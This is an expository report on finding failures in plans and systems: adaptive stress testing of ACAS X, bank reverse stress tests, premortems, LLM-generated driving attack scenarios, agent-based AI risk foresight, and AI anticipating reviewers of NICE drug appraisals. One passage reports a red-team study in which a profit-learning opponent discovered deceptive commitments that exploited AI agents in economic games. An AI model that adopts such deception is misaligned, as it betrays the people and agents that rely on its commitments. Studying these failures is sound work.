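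In adversarial scenario generation, an algorithm searches for scenarios that make a system fail. It proposes a scenario, runs the system in it and receives a reward that rises as the system comes closer to failing. Over thousands of attempts, it concentrates on the scenarios that bring the system closest to failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied this method to prototypes of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was then developing.

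ACAS X monitors the surrounding airspace, and 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision it instructs the pilot to climb, descend or hold a certain vertical speed. The units on nearby aircraft exchange messages so that they do not send two pilots the same way. The researchers define a failure as a near-collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. No such system can prevent every near-collision, because pilots take time to react, and alerting them early enough in every case would raise too many needless alarms.

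### The simulated encounter

Each search starts with two aircraft whose positions, speeds and headings come from a statistical model of American air traffic that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory built from radar records. The researchers drew starting positions that were realistic but likely to lead to trouble. Both simulated aircraft carry the real ACAS X prototype, a compiled program that the researchers could run but not look inside. The sensors have no noise, and pilots always obey instructions, responding to the first after five seconds and to any later one after three.

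The search controls the disturbances, which here are the pilots' own manoeuvres. Every second, a pilot who is not following an instruction may change speed, climb rate or turn rate. A pilot who is following one can still turn and change speed. The search controls these manoeuvres indirectly by picking a seed, the number that starts the simulator's random number generator. The generator then draws a manoeuvre from the radar-based model, so strange manoeuvres come up rarely. Because a given seed always produces the same manoeuvre, a list of up to 50 seeds is enough to replay an entire encounter.

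### The reward and the search

The reward has three parts:

- log p(x | s) for each second before the end, where p(x | s) is the likelihood of the disturbance x when the simulation is in state s
- a fixed bonus, R, if the encounter ends in a near-collision
- −d if it ends safely, where d is the distance between the aircraft at their closest point

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying likelihoods, so the most likely encounter that ends in a near-collision scores highest. For example, if one route to a near-collision takes three manoeuvres with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and another takes two with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.001, the logarithms add up to −4.6 for the first and −7.6 for the second. The first route scores higher even though it is longer.

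Without the likelihood term, the search could return absurd failures. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into your lane at the last moment. No driving system can avoid that crash, so it reveals little about the system. Without the miss distance, all safe encounters would score about the same apart from their likelihood, and the score would not reflect that passing 600 feet apart is closer to failure than passing two miles apart. The gap between the bonus and the penalty must be large enough for any near-collision to outscore any miss.

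The algorithm, called Monte Carlo tree search, stores the seeds it has tried as a branching tree. In each round it starts at the beginning of the encounter and repeatedly follows the branch with the highest value of

Q + c √(ln N / n)

where Q is the average reward that followed when earlier rounds took this branch, N is the number of visits to the branching point, n is the number of those visits that took the branch, and c (here 100) sets how much the search explores. A branch can win because it has done well or because the search has rarely tried it. New branches appear slowly, so a point has about 25 of them after 100 visits. Once a round goes beyond the stored tree, random seeds complete the encounter, and the result updates the averages along the route. After 2,000 rounds, the algorithm returns the best encounter it has seen.

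Lee and colleagues compared the tree search with random sampling on 100 encounters, giving each method the same computing time on a laptop. The tree search found more near-collisions when given more time, while random sampling found none at any time limit. Random sampling does find near-collisions over millions of runs, and it is needed to estimate how often they happen because the tree search shows only how they happen.

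### The near-collisions it found

The search found a near-collision in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft. In one, ACAS X told a pilot to climb away from the other aircraft, but the two swapped altitudes during the five seconds before the pilot reacted, so the pilot began climbing from below it. Others involved a fast turn combined with a steep descent, or a pilot who did the opposite of the instruction before obeying it. In some, an aircraft in level flight suddenly accelerated up or down towards another that was about to pass. Most near-collisions had several causes.

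With three aircraft, the search found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. The most instructive involved the messages that aircraft exchange, one pair at a time, to coordinate which climbs and which descends. In rare cases all three aircraft received conflicting messages, ACAS X gave them the same climb rate, and they converged without gaining any vertical separation. When Lee and colleagues reported this, they learned that the ACAS X engineers already knew of the flaw and were working on it. This is good evidence for the method, because the search found a real flaw without any prior information about it.

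The likelihoods also help to show which failures deserve attention first, though they are not the probabilities of an accident. The coordination failure scored 5.8 × 10⁻⁷, while a case in which one aircraft was trapped between two others scored 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁶. The ranking depends on the accuracy of the simulator, which leaves out the early notice of nearby traffic that ACAS X gives pilots. The researchers therefore judged the sudden manoeuvres to be even rarer than their scores implied.

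### Failures that separate two systems

The FAA was deciding whether to replace TCAS, the existing system, with ACAS X. The useful scenarios for that decision were those in which one system failed and the other did not. Lee and colleagues ran two simulators side by side from the same seeds, one with each system. The reward increased by the bonus if the system under test failed and decreased by it if the other system failed.

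The search covered 2,700 encounters in each direction and kept the ten best paths from each encounter, or 27,000 paths per direction. ACAS X failed and TCAS did not in 28 paths, from 10 starting positions. The reverse happened in 39 paths, from 22 starting positions. Large sets of random simulations also favoured ACAS X, which had 17 to 54 per cent fewer near-collisions than TCAS.

The search also showed that by choosing ACAS X over TCAS, the FAA would give pilots less time to respond when aircraft are climbing or descending fast, because ACAS X alerts them later to spare them needless alarms. TCAS had trouble when two aircraft met almost head-on at the same altitude. Its instructions came just as they crossed, the pilots' delayed responses brought the aircraft back together, and after a reversal they crossed twice more.

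This version of the search suits planners because a scenario in which one plan fails and its rival does not is by definition consequential. The waste plant's planners could reward the search for finding scenarios in which the plant costs more than renting, then check whether any of the chatbot's four stories resembles those scenarios.

### Starting from the failure without a simulator

Banks work backwards from failure in a similar way. An ordinary stress test calculates the loss from a scenario such as a recession, while a reverse stress test starts with the loss and looks for scenarios that could cause it. *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (2026) traces the official version to the Basel Committee, the international body that sets banking standards. In 2009 the committee described tests that start from insolvency or a breach of capital rules.

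In July 2026 the European Central Bank published the results of such a test for 110 banks in *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026). Each bank had to write a geopolitical scenario that would cut its main capital ratio (its best-quality capital relative to its risk-weighted assets) by at least three percentage points. The banks could not assume any new government support. Their scenarios ranged from wars and sanctions to cyberattacks, and about a quarter mentioned a conflict in the Middle East.

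Some banks needed far more extreme shocks than others to reach the target. Such a bank may be safe, or its model may barely react to bad news, which the ECB considers a concern. Reading the scenarios together also showed that 59 per cent of the banks planned to cut dividends or other payouts in a crisis, and 40 per cent planned to sell loans or other assets. Selling becomes harder if many banks try it at once, so each plan rests on an assumption about the other banks that is hard to see in one bank's scenario.

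The ECB ran this as a supervisory exercise and did not compare these banks with others that used ordinary stress tests, so the results do not show that working backwards finds more. The ECB also set the target well short of failure, at a loss a little worse than those in past crises.

The waste plant shows how the measure of plausibility affects a reverse test. In the scenario with the least waste, the plant receives 42,000 tonnes a year and needs 40,000. If only one input changes, the plant becomes the worse choice when the population or the waste per resident falls by more than 6.7 per cent, or when the neighbour's contribution falls by more than 16.7 per cent. A search for the smallest percentage change would find a shrinking population and miss the neighbour, which could withdraw all its waste when the contract ends. The aircraft search used radar data to determine which disturbances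 were likely. Planners under deep uncertainty have no agreed substitute for such data, so they should hold each input fixed once it has produced a failure and search again. The third search would then find the neighbour, provided the spreadsheet treats its contribution as an input.

### Premortems

In a premortem, which needs no model, a team imagines that its plan has already failed, and each member explains why. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, recommended the method to managers and cited a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. He wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 per cent better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. Collins, in *The premortem*, points out that people in the experiment produced about 30 per cent more reasons, but that the experiment did not assess their quality.

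Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, had 178 university students assess a lockdown plan for H1N1 flu using one of five methods. The premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or only cons, did. Lower confidence is often an improvement, but it does not show that the students had found the plan's real weaknesses. In experiments with 2,345 participants, people doing a premortem also tended to blame the weather or bad luck rather than their own skill or effort. An island council might blame a late harbour cable and overlook its own decision to order the ferries first.

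Language models can do premortems too, and the evidence on them is mixed. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) used prompts that included a premortem to ask models which questions a forecast would depend on. The models then made each forecast many times, and the researchers extracted the questions on which those forecasts disagreed. They pooled the two lists, grouped questions that the same evidence would settle, and calculated the share of groups that included questions from both lists. For 59 basketball games the share was 13 per cent, worse than the 39 per cent expected from shuffling the labels at random.

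Most of these models were small, and the researchers weighted every question equally, so the missed questions may not have been the important ones. Still, the models named the questions after reading the same reports they used for the forecasts, so they did not lack information. A planner who asks a model once what could make a plan fail should also have it assess the plan ten or twenty times and compare the reasons it gives.

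Language models do better when they examine a plan one step at a time. *SIMMER* (2026), a benchmark for plans written by language models, includes a method in which the model imagines the consequences of each action before continuing. This method reduced immediate failures by 73 to 80 per cent and hidden failures by 69 to 72 per cent for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Asking the same models to criticise and revise the whole plan reduced total failures by a little over 40 per cent. The benchmark counts only failures that its world model can represent.

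### Language models that write attacks on self-driving cars

Developers of self-driving cars need dangerous situations for testing, and recorded traffic contains few. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, had language models turn descriptions such as "a car cuts in at a short gap" into formal rules. Each rule specifies which vehicle may move to satisfy it. A solver then makes the smallest change to an existing traffic scene that creates the threat, and works out how the car under test could respond. Without the restrictions on which vehicle may move, the solver met the safety rules by moving the threatening vehicle out of the way, and the share of valid scenarios fell from 71 per cent to 1 per cent.

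An unavoidable crash is as useless here as it was for ACAS X, so Zeng and colleagues wrote separate programs to judge the scenarios. The attacker must create a real threat, stay on the road and avoid other traffic, and the car under test must have a way out. For two common attacks, 284 of 400 attempts passed these checks. In all 284, a car that kept its course until it had time to react and then braked in its lane at no more than 2 metres per second squared would have avoided a collision.

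The researchers also compared the attackers' movements with recorded driving. The attackers' accelerations differed from the recordings by about 0.9 metres per second squared on average in one dataset and 1.1 in the other, while two random halves of the recordings differed from each other by 0.15 and 0.10. Some difference is inevitable because the attackers are supposed to drive unusually, and there is no set threshold for when their driving becomes unrealistic.

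Staying close to normal driving also makes the attacks mild. In the default scenarios where the car ahead brakes, the car under test typically needed to brake at only 0.5 metres per second squared. When the researchers required a more severe threat, one AI driving program failed in 42 per cent of 64 cases, up from 13 per cent in the default search.

Zeng and colleagues checked the range of their scenarios against the 37 types of pre-crash situation that the US road safety agency recognises. The pipeline produced a valid scenario for 11 of them, a recall of 30 per cent, or 47 per cent if types are weighted by their share of crashes. For four of the 11, only one attempt was valid.

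| Result | Types |
|---|---|
| At least one valid scenario | 11 |
| Attempted, but no valid scenario | 5 |
| Signals, vehicles or manoeuvres missing from the data | 7 |
| Outside the method, such as crashes involving one vehicle or an animal | 14 |

Other projects handle realism differently. In *AnchorDrive* (2026), a language model steers the traffic into danger, and a second model, trained on real driving, redraws the movements to make them realistic. A language model can also judge realism. However, Wu, Lu and Arrieta (2025) found in *A Tool for Benchmarking Large Language Models' Robustness* that models differ in how consistent their judgments stay when a scenario changes slightly. Anyone using a model this way should at least give it several versions of the same scenario.

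In finance, *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations* (2026) makes past observations more extreme while preserving the combinations that drive large losses. This keeps the scenarios plausible, but it probably also excludes combinations that have never happened.

### When a search finds nothing

In 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters, the search found no near-collision. Lee and colleagues could not tell whether none was possible from those starting positions or whether the algorithm had missed one. Their comparison with random sampling shows that a search can find no failures even when some exist, because random sampling found none in a set of encounters where the tree search found some.

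With random sampling, testers can calculate how much a result with no failures proves. If 10,000 independent runs contain no failure, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. ACAS X, at 1.7 failures in 10,000, would pass such a test about 17 per cent of the time. No such calculation works for the tree search, because each round depends on the earlier ones.

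The simulator also limits which failures the search can find. The coordination flaw needs three aircraft, so a search with two could not have found it. Lee and colleagues saw no failures caused by fast turns in the three-aircraft encounters, and they attributed this to the starting positions, which place the aircraft on a circle, all flying towards its centre. Since the simulated pilots always obey after a fixed delay, the search could not find a collision caused by a pilot who ignores an instruction.

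A fixed list of tests has the same weakness. In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents in four simple economic games. Agents that looked strong against fixed opponents became consistently exploitable when the opponent learned from its own profits. This opponent discovered deceptive commitments without being told how to cheat.

Formal methods can prove that a failure is impossible, because they examine every state of a model. *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues) reports that these methods have trouble with systems as large as ACAS X, so researchers have applied them to its core components, with simpler models of aircraft and pilots. The resulting proofs apply to the simplified version.

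A practical way to test a search for failures in a plan is to plant one. Someone who is not running the search adds a fatal combination to a copy of the model, such as a ferry service that goes bankrupt only if the cable is late and the old ferries have already gone. The search then runs for as many rounds as it did on the real plan. If it finds most of several planted failures of different kinds, then finding none in the real plan is some evidence that the plan has no failures of those kinds.

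## AI agents and human experts listing the risks of four AI products

When planners repeatedly ask a language model to list risks, it soon produces little that is new, but they cannot tell whether it has missed any. In *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) ran a risk-listing program 30 times on each of four AI products and compared its lists with what people came up with.

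### Six agents and a futures wheel

A futures wheel is a brainstorming method in which participants write a development in the middle of a page and ask what happens next. They write the answers around it and ask the same question about each one, usually for three rounds. If the development is a talking toy, someone might write that children take their science questions to it, then that parents get out of the habit of answering questions, and finally that schools have to do more of the explaining.

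The four products were a companion chatbot for lonely people, a soft toy that answers children's science questions, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and an app that matches people who want to end their lives with assisted-dying providers. Millions of people already use chatbots, but the app exists only as a concept.

The program gave the same wheel to six copies of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. The instructions differed only in a word or two describing the agent's attitude to AI: alarmed, skeptical, overwhelmed, curious, cautiously optimistic or enthusiastic. In a pilot without these attitudes, over 90 per cent of the third-round consequences were risks, and the researchers wanted benefits too. Each run had three steps:

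1. Each agent, without seeing the others' work, lists immediate consequences of the product, then consequences of those, and finally "systemic" consequences, which affect whole markets or societies.
2. Each agent sorts its own systemic consequences into risks, benefits and unclear cases.
3. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, combines the six lists of risks and removes duplicates.

An average run for the toy produced 86 consequences, of which 32 were risks and 27 remained after the last step. For the griefbot the figures were 110, 58 and 47.

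Fröhling and colleagues also tried two larger models for the first step, with ten runs each. GPT-5 produced about 122 consequences per run, compared with 81 for GPT-4.1 mini and 84 for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They kept GPT-4.1 mini because it was four times faster than GPT-5 and cost about a seventy-fifth as much. Planners now have stronger models than these, so the counts are weak evidence of what a current model would produce.

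### Comparing the agents with people

Eighty-four people filled in the same kind of wheel on a screen, each working alone. Half were laypeople and half were experts: teachers for the toy, psychologists for the griefbot, doctors and nurses for the assisted dying app, and software developers and designers for the chatbot. Forty-eight people had no help from AI. The other 36, who covered every product except the chatbot, could ask an AI system for ideas. The researchers then sorted and combined everyone's answers the same way as the agents'.

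Three groups rated the risks without knowing which ones came from people. In one study, 170 experts rated the risks the agents had listed for likelihood, severity, novelty and usefulness, among other things, and judged whether each was systemic. In another, 120 experts did the same for 89 risks that people had listed. Seven "domain leaders" took part in interviews and then rated risks from both the agents and people.

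The paper gives the number of risks the agents listed in the first study as 103 in some places and 110 in others. This report uses 110, the number the experts rated, of which they judged 103 to be systemic. Among people working without AI, the systemic share ranged from 12 per cent of the risks psychologists listed for the griefbot to all seven that doctors and nurses listed for the app.

Part of this difference comes from wording. The agents' instructions required effects on the scale of markets or societies, so where an expert wrote "Family relationship problems", the agents produced "Familial conflicts related to AI cause social fragmentation at scale". The experts also found the risks written by people easier to understand without further study. The ratings cover only the risks on each list, and the form did not ask raters what was missing.

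### What the lists left out

OpenAI's o3 model assigned each risk to one of the six categories that British officials recommend for sorting drivers of change. The table shows totals across all four products, calculated from the figures in the appendix.

| Category | Agents | People without AI | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social | 62 | 94 | 111 |
| Legal | 25 | 15 | 24 |
| Technological | 9 | 6 | 7 |
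| Economic | 7 | 13 | 13 |
| Political | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Environmental | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 110 | 130 | 157 |

According to the paper's main text, people named no political or economic risks. But according to the appendix, people working without AI named 15, or 12 per cent of their total, almost the same share as the agents' 13 per cent. They fell short of the agents mainly on political risks, naming two against the agents' seven, and five of those seven concerned the assisted dying app. AI assistance did not widen the range of topics, as about seven in ten risks were social with or without it.

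Neither the AI agents nor the human experts listed an environmental risk, so using the experts' lists as a reference would not have exposed the omission. The three models also produced almost no environmental effects in the trial runs, even in GPT-5's longer lists, so a larger model did not fix the problem.

Fröhling and colleagues suspect that the prompts and the training data led to the neglect of environmental risks. One likely cause is the definition of a systemic consequence in the third-round prompt, which mentions markets, public health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society but not the environment. That definition may have acted as a model boundary, and a planner could test this by adding the word "environment" and running the program again.

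The researchers also gave each list a diversity score between 0 and 1, based on how evenly its risks were spread over the six categories. The agents' scores ranged from 0.42 for the toy to 0.76 for the app. However, a list spread evenly over five categories, with nothing in the sixth, would score 0.90. The table is more useful for finding a missing category, which appears as a row of zeros.

The seven leaders reviewed 85 of the agents' risks, covering every product except the chatbot. They described the lists as comprehensive, and some said the lists included risks they would not have thought of. When the researchers asked what was missing, the leaders added 19 risks. One was the environmental burden of electronic waste from mass-produced toys, and another was that a child might tell only the toy about being abused, so no adult would find out. The second is clearly consequential, since a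 manufacturer who had thought of it would not want to sell the toy without some way to alert an adult. As with the pruned fault trees, the leaders' impression that the lists were complete was poor evidence that they were.

The agents may have missed fewer than 19 risks. Some of the leaders' additions overlap with risks the agents listed. For example, one leader worried that local governments would use the app to pressure vulnerable people, and the agents had already listed coercion of vulnerable people. Another addition, that policy debates overlook the everyday experience of dying, is more a criticism of the exercise than a risk of the app. The leaders also read only a representative list for each product, so a few of the 19 may appear somewhere in the output of the 30 runs.

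However, only two or three leaders considered each product, and four of the seven leaders were doctoral students. A larger or more senior group might well have found more risks. The 19 also cannot be used to estimate how many risks everyone missed, because the leaders had read the agents' lists first. Such an estimate requires two lists drawn up independently, as in a study of British cancer drug appraisals.

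### Why a list can stop growing before it is complete

The number of different risks and benefits rose with additional runs until it levelled off after about 20. This point, at which further runs of the same generator add almost nothing new, is called saturation. The researchers took this as a sign that 30 runs were a reasonable number. Saturation is a fair reason to stop adding runs, but it doesn't show that the list is complete, since a program that printed the same five risks every time would reach saturation on its second run.

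The runs also had similar mixes of topics, with an average similarity of over 0.95. This figure compares only the proportions of risks in the six categories, so two runs with entirely different risks could score 1. By the same measure, the 14 risks that laypeople named for the chatbot score 0.98 against the agents' 25, though the laypeople worried about losing their jobs and the agents listed the collapse of trust in mental health systems.

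The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and which also bears Alan Turing's name, puts a number on saturation. It estimates the missing mass, which is the probability that the next draw will be something not seen so far. As *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) explains, the estimate is simply the share of the sample made up of items that appear exactly once:

missing mass ≈ items seen exactly once / total draws

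This method works because a draw removed from the sample would be new compared with the remaining draws only if its item appeared exactly once. The share of draws whose item appears once therefore estimates how often another draw would produce a new item.

The algebra gives the same result. If item i has probability p(i), the chance that n draws all miss it is (1 − p(i))^n, so the expected missing mass is the sum of p(i)(1 − p(i))^n over all items. The expected number of items seen exactly once, divided by n, is the sum of p(i)(1 − p(i))^(n − 1), which is the expected missing mass after n − 1 draws.

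Fröhling and colleagues do not report this estimate, so the following figures are invented, apart from the average of 27 risks per run for the toy. Thirty such runs make 810 draws. If 24 risks appeared exactly once, the missing mass would be about 24/810, or 3.0 per cent. Another run of 27 risks would then add about 0.8 new ones on average. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the mean squared error is at worst about 0.62/n, which for 810 draws means a typical error of less than three percentage points. That result assumes independent draws, but the last step removes repeats, so risks from the same run are not quite independent and the estimate is only approximate.

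The 3.0 per cent estimate covers only what further draws from the same model, with the same prompts and attitudes, would produce. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) defines the missing mass in terms of the probabilities with which the sample was drawn, and for a language model those are the model's own. If the pipeline listed electronic waste as a risk once in 10,000 draws, there would be a 92 per cent chance of it not appearing in 810 draws, and its absence would add only 0.01 percentage points to the true missing mass. If the pipeline never listed it, it would add nothing. The estimate would still be 3.0 per cent if the leaders had added 60 risks for the toy instead of six.

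The estimate also depends on which risks count as the same. The program removed only risks with exactly the same meaning, and three of the 27 toy risks are about children failing to develop critical thinking. Combining such risks would leave fewer that appeared only once, which would lower the estimate without revealing anything about what was missing. It is best to set the rule for combining risks before the first run, and to treat a low estimate as a reason to change the generator.

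### Changing the model

Switching the generator to a different language model helps only if the models' ideas differ. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which covers more than 70 models, reports that individual models repeat themselves on open-ended questions and that different models often give strikingly similar answers. People seem to vary more. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites a study by Wenger and Kenett in which language models' answers to creativity tests were much more alike than people's.

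Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute part of this in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* Most such studies convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure how similar the embeddings are. The Hivemind researchers counted a similarity above 0.8 as convergence and used answers to unrelated questions, which score about 0.11, as their baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to the same question score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, and that 20 to 32 per cent of such pairs exceed 0.8. They concluded that the convergence was real but smaller than it had seemed.

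They also asked 15 models 50 times each for a metaphor about time, and 80.5 per cent of the answers compared time to a river. The answers contained 36 other metaphors, 23 of which appeared in fewer than seven answers each. Most of these rare metaphors came from answers that offered several, and 26 of the 37 metaphors never appeared in an answer that gave just one. A planner who repeatedly asks for the single greatest risk may therefore never see risks that would appear in a longer list.

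*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) used embeddings to compare three years of model releases and found that answers had become less diverse. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found the same decline with embeddings, but finer measures gave different results. It compared 15 open models from five families, one per family for each year from 2024 to 2026. On most measures, each model's own answers became more alike while different models' answers grew further apart. For example, differences between models in the content of individual sentences grew by 9.6 per cent.

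A second model now seems to add more than another run of the first, though perhaps not much more. Qiu and colleagues compared answers from 18 recent models sentence by sentence to measure how far apart they were. The average distance was 0.263 between two answers to the same question from the same model, 0.321 between answers to the same question from different models, and 0.559 between answers picked at random from all the questions. Switching models therefore increased the distance by only about a fifth as much as picking answers at random did. The researchers used small models because they needed at least 30 answers per question from each, and larger models may behave differently.

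### Changing the prompt

*Gacha Decoding* (2026) describes several ways to get varied answers from one model. A user can raise the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more common. A user can also change the prompt by asking for several distinct answers at once, telling the model to sketch an idea before answering, or adding a random string or a persona (a description of the person the model should play). Some recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, don't let users change the temperature while the model is reasoning, so any added variety has to come from the prompt.

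The six attitudes given to agents in the futures wheel study were minimal personas. Pessimistic agents produced mostly risks and optimistic agents produced more benefits, but a difference in attitude gives agents no reason to think about different subjects.

*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) explains why personas might help but are not enough. People start from different places because each knows a small and unusual part of what there is to know, whereas separate sessions with a language model all start from the same pooled knowledge. Within a session, early ideas also shape later ones, a problem called fixation. For example, a list of fitness products that begins with a smart device tends to continue with smart devices.

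Deng and colleagues asked people and GPT-4o for ten fitness products each, one at a time. They sorted the ideas by meaning because embedding similarity can mislead. A smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope scored 0.71, while two people's nearly identical suggestions to eat more fruit scored 0.37. Personas based on ordinary people made the sessions differ more from each other but worsened fixation. To counter this, they had the model write short titles, revise them to be more different from each other, and then expand them into full ideas. Combining this method with the personas produced more diverse ideas than people did, and the results held with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6.

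This is encouraging, but nobody has yet shown that the combination finds risks that would otherwise be missed. The experiment had no reference list of risks for the products, so the researchers could measure how much the ideas differed but could not tell which important ones were missing.

Simpler changes, such as rewording the request, may do less. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their request for a metaphor, including one that told the model to work out what most language models would write and then write something else. Embedding-based diversity rose under all five. The effective number of ideas, which gives rare ideas less weight than common ones, rose from 3.3 to about 4.0 under the two strongest rewordings, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The count is also uncertain because the model that labelled the ideas failed to classify about 40 per cent of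 the answers to the reworded requests. Still, a planner who measures diversity with embeddings could mistake new phrasing for new risks.

For the toy, a planner could replace the six attitudes with people such as a school secretary, a refuse collector and a grandfather who repairs radios, and have each agent revise its titles before writing them out. The refuse collector would probably mention electronic waste. But a planner who picks a refuse collector has already thought of waste, so drawing personas at random from a large collection or letting a program choose them would be better. *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) describes programs that select personas spread evenly or as far apart as possible, and reports gains in creativity on three benchmarks.

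### Finding known items and producing varied ones

A varied set does not necessarily match a reference list, as a study of software requirements shows. *Can LLMs Generate User Stories and Assess Their Quality?* (Quattrocchi, Pasquale and colleagues, 2025) repeated an experiment in which 30 students had interviewed a customer who wanted software for running summer camps. The students then wrote user stories, which are short statements of what a user needs and why. A researcher played the customer and answered from a hidden list of 53 stories.

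Quattrocchi and colleagues replaced the students and the customer with language models. Thirty copies of each of ten models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, interviewed the simulated customer twice and wrote roughly 50 stories each, 13,958 in total. A hidden story counted as found if its embedding had a similarity of at least 0.8 to that of any generated story. By that standard, the models had similar recall to people, but their stories were less diverse.

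The 0.8 threshold is fairly generous. When the researchers checked 40 pairs of stories at or above it, human judges agreed that the two stories meant the same thing in 29 pairs. At 0.85 the figure was 19 out of 20, so the researchers also used this stricter threshold.

The models could match people on the list and still be less varied, because the list contained only needs that the customer would describe if asked. Someone writing stories about a camp gets no credit on this measure for a need the customer never had in mind.

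## AI looking for missing analyses in British cancer drug appraisals

A reference list tests a scenario set better when every item on it mattered to someone with a say in the decision. England's drug approval system routinely produces such lists, because independent reviewers read each company's analysis and demand the scenarios it left out.

### How NICE reviews a drug

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) tells the National Health Service in England which new drugs to pay for. Under the procedure in NICE's *Guide to the processes of technology appraisal* (2018), the drug's maker submits the main evidence, and an academic organisation independent of NICE reviews it. NICE now calls the reviewers the external assessment group, or EAG.

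The submission includes a model that estimates what the drug costs for each quality-adjusted life year (QALY) it adds. One QALY is a year of life in full health, and a year in poorer health counts for less. In April 2026 NICE raised the range it considers good value from £20,000–£30,000 to £25,000–£35,000 per QALY, according to pharmaphorum's *UK pharma policy at a turning point*.

Cancer trials often end while many patients are still alive, so the model has to assume how long the drug's benefit lasts. A scenario analysis reruns the model with an assumption like this one changed. In an invented example, a drug costs £60,000 more per patient than the current treatment and adds two QALYs, or £30,000 per QALY. If the benefit wears off after five years and the drug adds only 1.5 QALYs, the cost per QALY rises to £40,000, which is above the range. This scenario is consequential, and the company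 would have a commercial reason to leave it out.

When the reviewers find that an analysis is missing, they ask the company for it or run it themselves. NICE's committees seem to take the reviewers' figures seriously. The ABPI, the British drug industry's trade association, found that the cost per QALY behind a decision was closer to the reviewers' estimate than to the company's in 55 per cent of appraisals in 2023–2024, a share that later rose to 70 per cent. But some of the added analyses must have made little difference, so the reviewers' list includes routine omissions as well as consequential ones.

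### Anticipating the reviewers

Srivastava, Irfan and Swami (2026), in *The Scenario Analyses You Forgot Are the Ones the EAG Runs*, tested whether a language model could find these omissions before the reviewers did. They presented the study in November 2026 at ISPOR Europe, a health economics conference in Vienna.

The researchers took completed appraisals of cancer drugs and extracted the scenarios that companies had submitted, along with the further analyses that reviewers had requested or run, which they treated as the omissions. For each appraisal, the AI system searched the company's model and evidence for relevant passages and used them to identify assumptions that reviewers were likely to challenge. It then proposed a ranked list of scenarios, giving for each the assumption, the reason to question it, its relevance to the decision and the model input to change. Two senior health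 economists judged whether the scenarios were valid and material, and whether they relied on anything the submission did not support.

The system found most of the omitted analyses. It did best on recurring topics identified in the team's 2022 review of cancer appraisals, such as how to extend survival curves beyond the end of a trial, how long the benefit lasts and how long patients stay on treatment. It did worse where an analysis depended mainly on outside clinical judgment. For example, a cancer doctor might know that patients in ordinary hospitals are frailer than those in the trial, a fact that may not appear in the company's model. The system also proposed eight valid scenarios that neither the companies nor the reviewers had run.

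A health economist with a one-page checklist of the recurring topics might have found many of the same omissions. Applying such a checklist to the same appraisals would show how much the language model adds, but the researchers report no such comparison.

The researchers traced every scenario they kept to an input in the company's model, which is good evidence that the system did not make things up. But if they dropped scenarios they could not trace, they would also have dropped any scenario about something the company had left out of its model altogether.

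The published account is a conference abstract. It gives no figure for recall or precision, so "most" could mean 55 per cent or 95, and it gives neither the number of appraisals nor the name of the language model. The researchers work for ConnectHEOR, a London consultancy in health economics, so they have an interest in the result. The appraisals are also public. NICE's *Developing the guidance*, part of its current manual, lets NICE use any submitted material that is not confidential in its committee papers. A language model trained on those papers may have reproduced the reviewers' demands from its training data rather than predicted them.

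### Recall and precision in one appraisal

The same consultancy presented a smaller study at the conference that does give figures and guards against this problem. In *Mock EAG-Style Reviews Using Generative AI to Anticipate HTA Critique*, Irfan, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 draft a review of a company's submission on lorlatinib, a lung cancer drug. They chose this appraisal because it was published after GPT-5.4's training data ended. The model could still have learned from older reviews what reviewers of cancer drugs tend to ask, but it could also use that knowledge on any new drug.

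The real reviewers' report contained 14 key issues, such as survival data from too short a follow-up. The system listed 19, of which 12 matched. If G is the generated list and R is the reference list, then:

recall = |G ∩ R| / |R| = 12/14 = 0.86

precision = |G ∩ R| / |G| = 12/19 = 0.63

As with coverage and density, neither figure means much without the other. The recall figure is also very uncertain because it is based on only 14 issues. Even if those were a random sample of the issues that reviewers raise, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere between 60 and 96 per cent.

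The researchers judged 16 of the system's 19 issues valid, including four that the reviewers had not listed. The system's precision is 0.63 if those four count as mistakes and 0.84 (16/19) if they count as valid. The four also show that the reference list was incomplete. Adding them to the reviewers' 14 makes 18 valid issues, of which the system found 16 and the reviewers 14. This comparison somewhat favors the system, because the team that built it also decided which of its extra issues were valid.

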